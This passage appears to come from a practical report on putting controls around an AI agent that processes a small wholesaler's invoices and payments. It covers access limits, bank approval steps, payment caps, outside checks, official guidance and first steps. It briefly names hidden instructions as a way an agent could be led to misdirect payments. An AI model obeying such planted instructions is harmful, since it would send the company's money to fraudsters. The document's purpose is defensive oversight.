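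The permission table lets the agent read only the invoice folder, but the standard mail permissions for outside applications usually cover a whole mailbox. The simplest solution is to give invoices their own address and a mailbox used for nothing else. If a system cannot limit the agent to the access in the table, and the company cannot work around this, the agent should not be connected to it.

### When one person does everything

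The wholesaler can have one person change suppliers' bank details and another release payments. In a company of eight, the same person may add suppliers, change their details and pay them. This is riskier if that person also instructs an agent, because one stolen login would then be enough to redirect a payment and send it.

The best substitute is usually an approval step at the bank. Many business accounts can require a second person to approve a payment, and this works even if a thief controls the accounting software. The owner could approve payments to new payees and payments above a set amount. The banking app will show the payee and the amount but probably not the order, so this protects better against fraud than against mistakes such as paying for 100 lamps when only 90 arrived.

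Another option is for an outside bookkeeper to check a random sample of payments every month, along with all changes to bank details, which will be few. The bookkeeper should get the statement directly from the bank, since the employee who makes the payments could alter an exported copy.

A monthly check finds problems late, but a lower daily cap can partly make up for the delay. Between independent checks, an agent can wrongly pay out at most the daily cap multiplied by the number of working days.

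| Independent check | Cap of $5,000 a day | Cap of $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Every month (21 working days) | $105,000 | $21,000 |

Checking the bank statement weekly reduces the possible loss by about as much as cutting the cap to a fifth of its level, without delaying any invoices. For many small companies, a 15-minute check every Friday will therefore be a better choice than a very low cap. The check must be done by someone other than the person who makes the payments.

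### Official advice, and what to do first

The security advice small companies are most likely to come across was not written for AI agents. Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the British government, requires controls in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and software updates. One company told DSIT that the scheme was an excellent structure for "a smallish business". But a company could meet all five requirements and still let an agent pay any supplier any amount. The government's other main guide, *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, also covers logging, incident plans and suppliers, but is aimed at medium and large organisations.

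The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list what an organisation should have in place before using an AI agent, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job is finished and regular tests of the incident plan. They also advise using only components that the owner fully understands. A small company can test its incident plan by itself, but whether credentials expire with the job depends largely on the vendor. It can't fully understand a product it buys, but it can find out what the product connects to and what happens when the connection is cut. IMDA also advises the inexpensive step of telling the people who use an agent what it can do, what data it can see and what they are responsible for.

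Few small companies will read this guidance. Only 17 per cent of British businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, and when DSIT asked where they looked for guidance, 1 per cent named the National Cyber Security Centre and 27 per cent named an outside consultant or IT provider. The wholesaler's main source of advice is therefore likely to be its contractor, who may know a lot about firewalls but very little about agents, and who earns money from any extra work. Helen Marsh can ask the contractor to demonstrate each control, because she doesn't need technical knowledge to see that a payment has been refused.

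If the wholesaler could spare only one working day, it should do these four things, in this order:

1. Leave the agent without permission to release payments or change bank details (one hour). This limits the damage from both mistakes and hidden instructions.
2. Turn on two-factor login for the administrator, email and accounting accounts (three hours).
3. Give the agent its own account, and show two people in the company how to disable it (two hours).
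4. Make a backup that the agent cannot delete, and restore it once (two hours).

With this short version, the bookkeeper still has to release all 600 payments. The company doesn't need the policy check, the planted errors or the overnight alerts until it wants the agent to make payments by itself.
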